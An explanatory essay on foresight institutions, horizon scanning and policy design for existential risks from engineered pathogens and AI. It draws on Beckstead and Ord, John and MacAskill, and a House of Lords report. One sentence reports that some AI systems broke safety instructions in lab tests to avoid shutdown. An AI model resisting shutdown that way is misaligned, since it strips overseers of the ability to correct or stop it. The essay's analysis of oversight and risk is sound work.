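# Foresight Institutions and the Role of Scientists in Reducing Existential Risks from New Technologies

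## What foresight institutions are and what they are meant to do

A foresight institution is a standing body that identifies future dangers or opportunities and reports them to decision-makers. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes examples ranging from Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures to a US Forest Service project that looks for changes likely to affect forests. Most of this work concerns ordinary policy. Researchers who study extreme risks want these bodies to take on the harder task of identifying, while governments still have time to act, technologies that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

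### Existential risk

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half covers a collapse that leaves survivors but no prospect of recovery. A war that killed a hundred million people would not meet the definition if the world recovered.

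They worry more about technology than about natural risks such as asteroids, partly because humans have survived natural risks for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If those risks had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping humans out in any given century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, a little under 2%, so the true risk is probably lower. *Homo erectus* lasted about 18,000 centuries, which gives a tighter bound, since a species facing a 1 in 5,000 risk per century would last that long less than 3% of the time. (The chapter mistakenly puts this below 2%, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.) The argument is somewhat weaker than it looks, because any species able to make it must have survived. But the median mammalian species lasts about 2.2 million years, which also suggests that the natural risk is low.

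We have no such record for dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons were the first invention that could have killed most of the world's people, and they have existed for about eighty years. John F. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

Writers on existential risk now name engineered pathogens and AI most often. Natural diseases are limited because a germ that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone runs out of hosts, but genetic engineering could remove that limit. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally produced a strain with a fatality rate of 60%, even in mice immune to the original. Beckstead and Ord add that engineering a virus takes far less knowledge and equipment than building a nuclear weapon, so a single terrorist group might one day do it.

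AI raises two separate worries. One is that people might use it to do enormous harm, perhaps through biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The other worry is that people could lose control of AI systems. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist, and some systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

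That doesn't make a catastrophe likely, and experts have long disagreed about the risk. In 2009 about 20 leading AI researchers met to discuss the social effects of their field, and the group that looked at long-term dangers was sceptical of any large-scale loss of control. Five years later, Beckstead and Ord concluded from the disagreement that nobody could rule the risk out, so governments should include it in their horizon scanning.

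### Five kinds of looking ahead

Foresight is the broad term for several easily confused activities, including horizon scanning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it in *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". For the 2026 AI safety report, for example, the OECD wrote four scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A ministry can check whether its plans would hold up in each scenario without having to believe in any one of them.

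Horizon scanning is the part of foresight that involves a structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) says the search should look beyond the current parliamentary term. Wintle and her co-authors distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for new issues, from issue-centred scanning, which watches a known issue for signs that it is emerging. Their main example is an annual scan by conservation scientists. About 25 experts each submit two to five short, anonymous summaries of possible issues, and everyone scores the whole list. The group keeps the highest-scoring issues, roughly twice as many as it will finally need, and each participant investigates about five that someone else proposed, usually outside their own specialism. The group then debates the issues at a workshop,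 scores them again, and publishes the top 15 in a journal. The anonymity and the second round of scoring are meant to stop well-known participants or confident speakers from determining the result.

Technology assessment begins later, once people know which technology they want to study. It examines the technology's likely effects and the policy options, usually for a legislature. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. For example, a scan might identify mosquitoes with an engineered gene that spreads through wild populations. An assessment would then examine how releasing them would affect malaria and ecosystems, and what a legislature could do about it.

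Forecasting puts a probability or a date on a specific event. In 2012 Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Beckstead and Ord report that the median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The median respondent also gave an 8% chance that the result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Only 29 of the 100 replied, and Beckstead and Ord warn against taking the numbers at face value, partly because expertise in building AI differs from expertise in predicting its effects on society. Still, numerical forecasts have a great advantage over scenarios, because people can score them later if there are enough of them.

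A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts whom governments appoint to summarise what is known on a subject. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN's new AI panel has a rule similar to the IPCC's, that its findings should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Panels work best where there is a large literature to summarise, whereas horizon scans cover subjects where the literature is thin. Wintle and her co-authors cite an earlier writer, Schultz, who saw a contradiction between horizon scanning and evidence-based policy for this reason. In practice the categories overlap. The 2026 AI safety report is a scientific assessment, but it also uses forecasts commissioned from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, because there was not much settled science on the future of AI.

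### Too early to know, too late to act

All of these activities run into a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set out in 1980. While a technology is young, a government could steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control becomes harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it. For example, a city that has spent fifty years building suburbs for the car cannot easily reduce its dependence on cars.

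There are two ways to address the dilemma: learn about harms sooner, which is what a foresight institution is for, or stay in control of the technology for longer. Much of Collingridge's own advice concerned the second. Genus and Stirling think that later writers cite the dilemma and skip his remedies. They list several: keep other technical options open, choose designs that tolerate mistakes, prefer many small units to a few very large ones, and above all make decisions that can be corrected. They also point out that avoiding a big mistake may not require detailed knowledge of the new technology, because knowing how similar decisions went in the past can be enough.

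Correcting mistakes after they happen works less well for existential risks than for power stations, because it depends on people surviving to make the corrections. Early warning is therefore most useful for existential risks, but warnings about them are also the hardest to check against experience.

In AI policy, the same problem is called the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to act well, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but that waiting may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI capabilities jump suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes this passage at length.

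Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched. With AI, the speed of progress makes the dilemma sharper. As Bengio, Clare and their co-authors describe it, the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while a major law takes years, so the evidence may be out of date before a parliament has finished debating the law. AI companies also hold much of the evidence, including what problems came up in development and how a model did on internal tests, and they often don't publish it.

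Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to the common response of waiting for better evidence before regulating. Somebody has to collect that evidence, and those best placed to do so may have reasons not to. Rules that make companies document and disclose what they find produce evidence, so delaying these rules for lack of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. They also warn against reading too much into a clean safety record, since the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before the launch that destroyed it. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

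Their opponents include a group of seventeen researchers who want strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That group also wants testing and incident reporting, so the two camps disagree mainly about more drastic measures, such as banning a whole class of AI systems. A disclosure rule would not settle whether a government should impose such a ban, and the demand for strong evidence seems much more reasonable in that case. Some of the measures proposed against existential risks are similarly drastic.

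### Four links between a warning and a lower risk

Suppose a scanning team notices a laboratory method that would let a small group assemble a dangerous virus. For the team's work to make anyone safer, four things have to happen:

1. The body foresees the danger, and the danger is real.
2. Its warning reaches people with the power to act, in time for them to act.
3. Those people decide something different from what they would otherwise have decided.
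4. The changed decision lowers the risk.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The team may be right and send its report to a department that has no authority over laboratories. A minister may read it and announce a policy that was already on the way. Or a government may order its DNA suppliers to screen their customers, and the buyers go to a supplier abroad. The losses also multiply: if each link held half the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen. (The figures are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

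A warning about a danger that isn't real can reach a minister and change a decision just as well as a true one, and the country then pays for a remedy it didn't need.

People who work in foresight complain most about the difficulty of getting findings into policy. Wintle and her co-authors accept that useful findings may have no effect, because other factors often drive decisions. They think this risk may be greater when researchers run a scan on their own initiative than when a government has asked for one, and they note that it is often unclear whose job it is to bring the results into policy. The OECD (2023) calls for high-level demand, a clear mandate, skilled staff, a place in the ordinary policy process and some way of learning from results. These conditions are sensible, but most of them concern getting a warning heard, and a government that hears a warning can still choose a bad remedy.

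The fourth link is the hardest to study for existential risks. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody can observe whether a policy prevented it or whether it was never going to happen. Researchers therefore have to count things such as warheads or laboratory accidents and argue that fewer of them means a lower risk.

### What counts as influence

"Influence" can mean several things in this field because politicians can use research in different ways. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, divides these uses into three standard kinds. Instrumental use means that evidence directly shapes a particular decision, as when a committee reads a study of virus assembly and writes its recommended screening rule into a bill. Conceptual use means that evidence changes how decision-makers understand a problem, without settling a particular decision. The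 same committee might shift its attention from locks on laboratory doors to who can order DNA by post, though a bill may not follow for years. Tactical use means citing evidence to defend or attack a position already held. For example, a senator who always opposed the bill might quote the study's paragraph on uncertainty.

Instrumental use is the easiest to see because it can be tied to a specific decision. Conceptual use may matter more, since one change of mind can affect many later decisions, but it is harder to trace. By the time a new law appears, the lawmakers may not remember where the idea came from. Crowley and colleagues mention scholars who think that direct use is rare unless a statute requires it, and that research mostly works by slowly changing how people see a problem. If those scholars are right, a study that counts only direct effects will make foresight institutions look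 weaker than they are. A study that counts citations can make them look stronger than they are, because it would include the senator's quotation even though the senator had already decided how to vote.

The sensible test of whether a foresight institution, warning or campaign has influenced policymakers is whether a decision, or their understanding of a problem, differs from what it would have been otherwise. Instrumental use changes a decision and conceptual use changes understanding, so both count as influence. Tactical use, in which policymakers quote work to support a position they already hold, counts only if the quotation persuades someone else.

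### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether foresight institutions work, and no single kind covers the whole chain well.

| Kind of evidence | Links that it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | All four, but only as argument | Can show that a design might work, not how often it does |
| Tests of forecasting accuracy | Foreseeing the danger | Most questions that people can score are about common or near-term events |
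| Randomised experiments, including field experiments (trials on people doing their ordinary work, such as legislators in office) | Reaching decision-makers; changing decisions | Short trials, usually on everyday policy |
| Comparisons of bodies created and abolished | Reaching decision-makers; changing decisions | Governments choose which bodies to create or close, so other causes get mixed in |
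| Historical cases | All four, including whether the risk fell | Few cases, famous ones get most of the attention, and the counterfactual is a matter of judgement |
| Surveys and public deliberation | Whether a warning moves the public, and through it the people who decide | Opinions may not last or turn into policy |
| Observation of the new AI bodies | Foreseeing the danger; reaching decision-makers; early signs of changed decisions | Too recent to show much about whether risk has fallen |

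## The case for a permanent body, and the case against

The argument for a permanent foresight institution has four premises:

1. People can see some technological dangers in advance.
2. Elections and markets give politicians and companies too little reason to look for them.
3. A permanent body looks better than inquiries that a government sets up one at a time.
4. Decision-makers will use what the body finds.

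Critics have disputed all four claims. The weakest is that decision-makers will use the findings, and this affects how such a body should spend its money.

### Can anyone see the dangers coming?

History gives the first premise some support. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case histories, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in every case in the first volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. But a book about early warnings will include cases that had them, so it can't show how many dangers arrive without warning.

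Existential risks are also harder to foresee than most of these hazards because they involve deep uncertainty, meaning that experts can't agree on the possible outcomes, let alone how probable they are. Medical records can show that a chemical is harming factory workers, but there are no such records for a pathogen that nobody has built. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at institutes for the study of existential risk, complain in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field has no settled way to compare risks backed by very different amounts of evidence.

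Supporters usually reply that the premise requires only that some dangers be visible, and that a body can be useful without estimating their probability. For instance, it could report that DNA suppliers don't know who their customers are, a problem worth fixing because it matters for a wide range of pathogens. As in the dispute over evidence and AI regulation, this argument is much more convincing for modest precautions than for drastic ones.

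Uncertainty also produces false alarms, which will outnumber true ones even in a good scan because grave dangers are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team scans 200 issues, of which 2 are grave. The scan catches 80% of the grave issues and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it would raise about 20 false alarms and fewer than 2 true ones.

| | Grave | Not grave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
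| Flagged | 1.6 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 178.2 | 178.6 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

Only 1.6 of the 21.4 flagged issues, or about 7.5%, are grave. The scan is still useful, since an issue picked at random had only a 1% chance of being grave, but any given warning will probably be wrong.

Acting on an alarm can be worthwhile even though most alarms are false. If the government responds to every alarm, it pays for 21.4 responses and benefits from 1.6 of them. The benefits exceed the costs if a response to a real danger saves more than about 13 times what a response costs (21.4 ÷ 1.6). If responses to real dangers work only half the time, the figure rises to about 27. For a danger that could kill millions of people, a few months of study or a rule that laboratories keep better records would easily meet this threshold. Closing down a whole field of research might not, especially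 if the field also produces vaccines.

A second review makes warnings much more reliable. Suppose another team investigates the flagged issues, keeps 90% of the grave ones and wrongly keeps 10% of the others. That leaves 1.44 true alarms and 1.98 false ones, so about 42% of warnings are right, and a response is worthwhile if it saves at least about 2.4 times its cost when the warning is right. The review causes some delay and slightly raises the chance of missing something grave. It also works only if the second team doesn't repeat the first team's mistakes. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap responses and spend more as the evidence improves.

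Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later research showed with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the suspected risk didn't exist. Four cases met this standard: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, such as acid rain, which damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was unsettled. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

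That conclusion is too strong. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objected that the study counted uncertain risks as real where nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. Such criteria would hide false alarms. The study also left out alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, and many of the 19.8 false alarms in the example would probably be of this kind. Because Hansen and Tickner started from alleged false alarms instead of from all warnings, their figures can't give a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because false alarms can do harm, as in the swine flu case, where the response caused some deaths and took resources away from other serious health risks.

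### Why elections and markets neglect them

The argument about markets is that a company searching for dangers in its own technology pays the whole cost of the search, while most of the benefit goes to other people, including its competitors. Fear of lawsuits normally gives it some motive to look, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction.

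*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by the philosophers John and MacAskill, gives the fullest account of political short-termism and sorts its causes into three groups.

Epistemic causes are gaps in what politicians know. Some of the resulting neglect is rational, because a benefit thirty years away is less certain than one next year and so should count for less. Some also comes from bias, since people respond more to vivid events than to trends and save effort by repeating whatever worked last time. John and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers may have done this with Covid-19, assuming that the new virus would behave like SARS and MERS instead of working from its own rate of spread and fatality rate.

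Motivational causes affect even well-informed politicians, who may be impatient or may care more about their friends, families and communities than about people who don't exist yet.

Institutional causes of short-termism would remain even if politicians were well informed and well motivated. Elections come every few years, so politicians prefer benefits that voters will notice before the next one. Official cost estimates often cover only a few years or a decade. Governments also can't bind their successors, so voters have good reason to doubt that a tax they pay now will still fund the promised benefit in twenty years.

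Spending on natural disasters illustrates the problem. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with government spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness. Yet it estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2010, only 3% of federal disaster spending went to preparedness, according to *Preparation versus relief* (2021), WashU's summary of research by Bechtel and Mannino.

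But short-termism varies more than this account suggests. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 studies and found mixed evidence that approaching elections make politicians avoid long-term policies. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, for example, but members of the US House of Representatives are more likely to vote for environmental laws before an election. Safe seats seem to reduce short-termism. Involving employers and unions in making policy also seems to reduce it, partly because the government can then compensate those who lose out.

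Politicians may also underestimate how much their voters care about the long term. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024) gave more than 1,500 elected politicians a choice between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem. They found no evidence that closeness to an election affected the choice, but politicians' beliefs about whether voters focus on the short or the long term strongly predicted it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which voters wanted more money for both, while legislators remained more willing to pay for relief. However, survey respondents can endorse preparedness without giving anything up, so Healy and Malhotra's election results are probably a better guide to the incentives politicians face.

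A body that supplies information should help if ignorance is part of the problem. Bechtel and Mannino traced opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its advantages, rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Distrust is harder to reduce by supplying information. In an American experiment that Ogami describes, voters rejected long-term pension reforms more because of distrust of government and the policy's complexity than because of impatience. Policies to reduce existential risks face both obstacles, since they are complicated and voters can't see the disasters they prevent.

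### Permanent bodies and occasional inquiries

A government usually sets up an inquiry after someone notices a problem, often because something has already gone wrong. It also chooses the inquiry's subject, members and closing date. John and MacAskill want permanent research institutes inside government that choose their own subjects and report regularly, so that long-term issues get attention even when no minister has asked about them. Permanent staff can also build on experience that is lost when an inquiry disbands. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, drew together case studies of scientific assessments and advised those who run them to build influence over time. They found some evidence, though only from one or two cases, that assessors improve with practice.

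Public-choice theory, which assumes that officials pursue their own interests much as everyone else does, suggests several problems with a permanent body. Its staff need a budget every year, so they have a reason to keep finding dangers whether or not there are any. If ministers control the budget, the staff also have a reason to avoid dangers that would embarrass ministers. Companies with money at stake will try to influence the findings, and future generations can't lobby against them. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some firms recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if someone linked their products to a hazard.

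John and MacAskill suggest keeping the institutes separate from existing government offices and letting professional associations choose the researchers. This would keep politicians from making the choice, but the associations may have interests of their own. An association of virologists, for example, might not be the best judge of who should assess the dangers of virology. Companies can also capture a temporary inquiry, perhaps more easily, so the risk of capture depends mostly on how a body is designed rather than on whether it is permanent. The incentive to keep finding dangers is a bigger problem for a permanent body. A partial remedy is to publish all its warnings, including those that come to nothing, in a form that outsiders can later check.

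Honest experts can still have unusual values. Beckstead and Ord take their definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's fuller account treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as one. Most people would probably disagree. Cremer and Kemp also note that a few very rich donors have funded much of the field, and they worry that fear of extinction could be used to justify exceptional measures that are themselves dangerous.

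Someone can reject Bostrom's vision of the future and still want a government to watch for engineered plagues. Cremer and Kemp themselves think the study of catastrophes is vital, and want researchers to separate it from theories about what the future should contain. A body that looked only for threats of mass death, published its reasons and left decisions to an elected legislature would avoid much of their criticism. It would still have to choose which dangers to study first, and that choice depends partly on values. John and MacAskill would therefore add assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, which they expect to have more public authority than a research institute.

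### Will anyone use the findings?

In 2001, the European Environment Agency concluded from its case histories that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats this judgement. This weakens the case for foresight institutions, because they mainly supply information.

Some critics go further and argue that politicians who care about the future will act without a new body, while those who don't will ignore it or never create it. One participant in *Representing future generations in the political process*, an online discussion, replied that the same argument would have ruled out votes for women and laws against discrimination. Political will also changes over time, and a body that a government creates in a period of concern may still be working when the next opportunity arrives. John and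 MacAskill suggest that legislatures could be required to read the reports and respond to them. That would get the reports read, but a minister could comply with a brief acknowledgement and do nothing more.

Suppose the four links between a warning and a lower risk have a 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 chance of holding, each assuming that the earlier ones held. Then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045, so the body removes 4.5% of the risk. The table shows the effect of improving one link while the others stay the same.

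| Link | Starting chance | Risk removed if the chance rises by 0.1 | Risk removed if the link never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing the danger | 0.6 | 5.25% | 7.5% |
| Reaching decision-makers in time | 0.5 | 5.4% | 9% |
| Changing the decision | 0.3 | 6% | 15% |
| Lowering the risk | 0.5 | 5.4% | 9% |

Improving the weakest step reduces the risk most, and here that step is changing the decision. Even perfect foresight would leave 92.5% of the risk in place. A body with these numbers should spend its next million on working with officials and legislators, unless improving its forecasts is much cheaper.

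The value of removing 4.5% of a risk depends on the size of the risk. If the danger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the body would save 360,000 lives on average, which would justify a very large budget for an office of fifty people. But someone could use this kind of arithmetic to justify nearly anything by putting in a large enough number, and it leaves out the harm that false alarms do.

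### What made environmental assessments influential

The research that Clark, Mitchell and Cash describe is useful here because it asked why governments act on some scientific assessments and ignore others. The researchers expected the answer to lie mostly in the content of the reports and the credibility of the science. After a first round of case studies, they concluded that an assessment needs three qualities in the eyes of the people who might use it:

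- **Salience:** they believe that it is relevant to decisions they have to make.
- **Credibility:** they believe that the science is sound.
- **Legitimacy:** they believe that the process was fair and took account of the concerns of those affected.

All three seemed necessary, though not sufficient, so excellent science couldn't make up for answering a question nobody in government was asking. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) similarly links success to raising all three together.

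The qualities depend on the audience as well as the report. A climate assessment might seem fair to officials in Washington but unfair to officials in Delhi who had little part in it. One of the case studies found that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries.

Improving one quality can also damage another. Cash, Clark and Alcock examined such trade-offs in 2002, using cases that included American water management and North Atlantic fisheries. If officials help to write an assessment, it will probably be more relevant to their decisions, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Choosing only the best scientists can also reduce trust, because some governments may have more confidence in a less distinguished expert from their own country.

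The ozone assessments are the most encouraging example. International scientists assessed the ozone layer in 1981 and in 1985, the year of the Vienna Convention. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals. The protocol required them to base later decisions on expert assessments of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), assessments in 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994 informed the later amendments and adjustments, which governments first agreed in London in 1990. This solved much of the problem of salience, because the scientists knew which decisions were coming and governments had promised to use the results.

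NOAA's *International Ozone-Layer Assessments* credits these reports with guiding policymakers as they strengthened the protocol. But NOAA helped produce the reports, and the order of events can't show what governments would have done without them. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and the development of substitute chemicals also encouraged governments to strengthen the protocol.

An assessment produced at Villach, Austria, in 1985 transformed the politics of climate change, which assessments in the 1970s and early 1980s had failed to change. In her case study, Wendy Torrance looks for the explanation in both the political context and the assessment's content. Another case study of acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe attributes the growing influence of assessments largely to political change rather than to changes in the assessments themselves. So timing accounts for some of the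 success that people might credit to good design. This slightly favours permanent bodies, which can have a report ready when the politics shift.

A permanent body could also influence the agenda without reducing the risk. John and MacAskill cite climate change as a catastrophic risk to which governments have failed to respond effectively, despite decades of assessments. Replacing the limited group of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer was much easier than replacing the world's main sources of energy.

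Clark and colleagues present their conclusions as propositions for others to test. Any test risks circularity, because a researcher may call an assessment salient only because governments acted on it. To avoid this, the researcher would have to measure the three qualities before anyone knew the outcome. Salience would probably be the hardest of the three for a body concerned with existential risk to achieve. Ozone scientists could show ministers measurements of damage that had already begun, whereas ministers warned about a virus that doesn't exist yet also have this year's hospital waiting lists to deal with.

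## Designs proposed for new institutions

Proposals for foresight institutions range from adding a few risks to a government's existing list, to creating a house of parliament that could block any law. They differ most in what happens after the institution issues a warning. In some designs it publishes a report and relies on publicity, while in others a minister has to respond to the report.

### Adding extreme risks to existing work

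Beckstead and Ord made the cheapest proposal, which involved no new body. They wanted the British government to consider existential risks in its existing horizon scanning, foresight programmes and risk assessments, and in research meant to guide policy. They also wanted an intelligence service to watch for misuse of engineered pathogens. They expected new regulation to be politically difficult, because the burden would fall on regulators and a few industries, while the benefits would be widely shared and mostly invisible.

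The officials who compile a national risk assessment already have security clearance and access to ministers, which a new body might take years to acquire. Even so, a government can list a danger and be unprepared for it. For a decade Britain ranked a pandemic in the highest tier of security risks, but its planners expected influenza and thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By January 2023 Covid-19 had killed about 211,000, as the chair of a House of Lords committee on risk planning pointed out in a debate reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2023).

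### An independent auditor

A House of Lords committee set out its own plan in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), after hearing from 85 witnesses. It blamed secrecy for much of the problem. Officials write the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document, largely in private, and most of the people who check it work for the government or were appointed by it. A partnership of public bodies that scrutinises parts of the assessment couldn't review all of it because some members lacked security clearance. The committee read a restricted version and concluded that much of it didn't need to be secret.

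Some witnesses wanted a minister for resilience. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, thought such a minister would be powerless, because nobody of that rank could make the prime minister and the chancellor shift spending from current problems to "something that is not happening".

The committee shared this concern and proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, at arm's length from ministers. A Government Chief Risk Officer would run it, and a standing council of outside experts would challenge its work. The office would set standards for preparation, audit government departments against them and commission research. Ministers would approve annual reports on the audits and put them before Parliament for debate. A new committee of both houses would have access to the classified assessment. The office would also work out what capabilities the country needed, and the government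 would use its findings to set a target for spending on resilience.

The committee wanted a target partly because Treasury guidance discounts benefits that arrive later. At an illustrative rate of 3% a year, £1 million of damage avoided in fifty years counts as about £228,000 today (£1 million ÷ 1.03^50). Some discounting is reasonable, since money can earn a return in the meantime, but Letwin argued that the method doesn't suit insurance against rare disasters. Discounting may not be the main obstacle, though. The committee also cited research that put the average benefits of reducing disaster risk at about four times the costs, so many projects would probably still look worthwhile after discounting.

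In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the government accepted a yearly parliamentary debate on the risk assessment. It had already set up a ministerial subcommittee that could oversee resilience. It agreed "with the principle" behind the new office, but put off deciding on it or a Chief Risk Officer until after a review of crisis capabilities and the Covid-19 inquiry. It also agreed with the principle of investing in resilience, but promised further work instead of a spending target.

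The government worried mainly that the office might weaken the accountability of the people most responsible for managing each risk, which could happen if departments came to see preparation as somebody else's job. But the committee was proposing an auditor, and company directors remain responsible for their accounts when an outside firm checks them.

The committee and the government also disagreed about how far ahead to look. The committee wanted 15-year assessments for unlikely risks and for the most significant ones. The government agreed to look up to five years ahead where appropriate, but said the uncertainty became unacceptable after two years for malicious threats. A two-year limit would exclude much of what researchers on existential risk want governments to examine, such as what a terrorist group might be able to do with biotechnology in ten years.

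By the 2023 debate, the government was planning to appoint a head of resilience to oversee departments' emergency planning. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one member asked how far this plan had progressed. Such a post would cover some of the Chief Risk Officer's work, but without an independent office to support it.

British governments normally reply to parliamentary committees, so this episode also shows what a duty to respond can achieve. The government gave the committee a detailed answer and made several real concessions, but postponed the most important recommendation.

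### Impact statements, citizens' assemblies and a second chamber

John and MacAskill want reforms that reach further into lawmaking. The research institutes they propose would track long-term trends, summarise research for legislators, analyse the likely effects of policies and identify issues that the election cycle leaves out. They also propose three other institutions.

A posterity impact statement would resemble the environmental studies that many countries require before a large construction project. If a bill would have significant effects beyond the usual two to four years, its supporters would have to research and publish them, and opponents could then criticise the study. The penalty for a harmful bill might only be embarrassment. In a stricter version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill also want these statements to use a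 zero rate of pure time preference, so a harm wouldn't count for less just because it happens later.

The expected damage is hard to estimate. Suppose a bill to expand research on viruses adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident costing £500 billion. The expected damage is £50 million. If the bill's supporters can defend an estimate of 1 in a million, the expected damage falls to £500,000, and there may be no data to show which estimate is right.

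Impact statements also apply only to proposed laws, but a company can train a more dangerous AI system, or a laboratory can make a more dangerous virus, without anyone introducing a bill. The statements would therefore be more useful for pensions or infrastructure than for most of the technologies that existential risk researchers worry about.

A futures assembly would be a permanent group of 50 to 250 citizens, selected by lottery to speak for future generations. Members would serve for about two years, long enough to gain some expertise but short enough to make capture by interest groups harder. They would earn about as much as national legislators, choose their own subjects and consult experts. Their advice wouldn't bind the government, but John and MacAskill think that ignoring a representative group of citizens would damage a government's reputation. That depends on the public hearing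 about the advice, so they want the assembly's work widely publicized.

Their most radical idea is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. The upper house might consist of randomly selected citizens, with some places reserved for randomly selected experts. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, judged either by agreed measures of performance or by the members of the upper house at that time. Those later members would know that their own successors would judge them.

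The pensions would give members little incentive to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose that the house reduces the chance of a catastrophe over thirty years from 2% to 1%. This changes the outcome in only one case out of 100, so pensions based on outcomes would barely reward it. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or collect a pension. Basing the pensions on measures such as the number of laboratory accidents would give members a stronger incentive, if fewer accidents do mean a lower risk.

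A veto also has limited value when the danger comes from doing nothing. The upper house could stop a law that weakened laboratory safety, but it couldn't make the lower house pass one that strengthened it.

John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and present it as a goal for the coming decades and centuries. They recommend starting with weaker bodies because the commissioners for future generations in Hungary and Israel had stronger powers and didn't last.

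### Scanning first and auditing later

In *Governing emerging technologies*, Henry Greely (2022), who studies law and the biosciences at Stanford, divides the oversight of a new biological technology into four stages: noticing that it might matter, reviewing early research, deciding whether to allow it, and monitoring its effects. He argues that ethics committees and regulators usually handle the middle two well, but that the first and last get too little attention.

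For the first stage, Greely proposes a Horizon Scanning Group with at least ten full-time professionals, mostly with doctorates, from fields such as biology, computer science and engineering. At least one would come from law or political science. After a short probation, staff would have contracts of several years and could be fired during that time only for good cause. Each year the group would publish a report on perhaps five technologies, with fairly specific recommendations for each. Greely suggests guaranteeing funding of $5–10 million a year for ten years.

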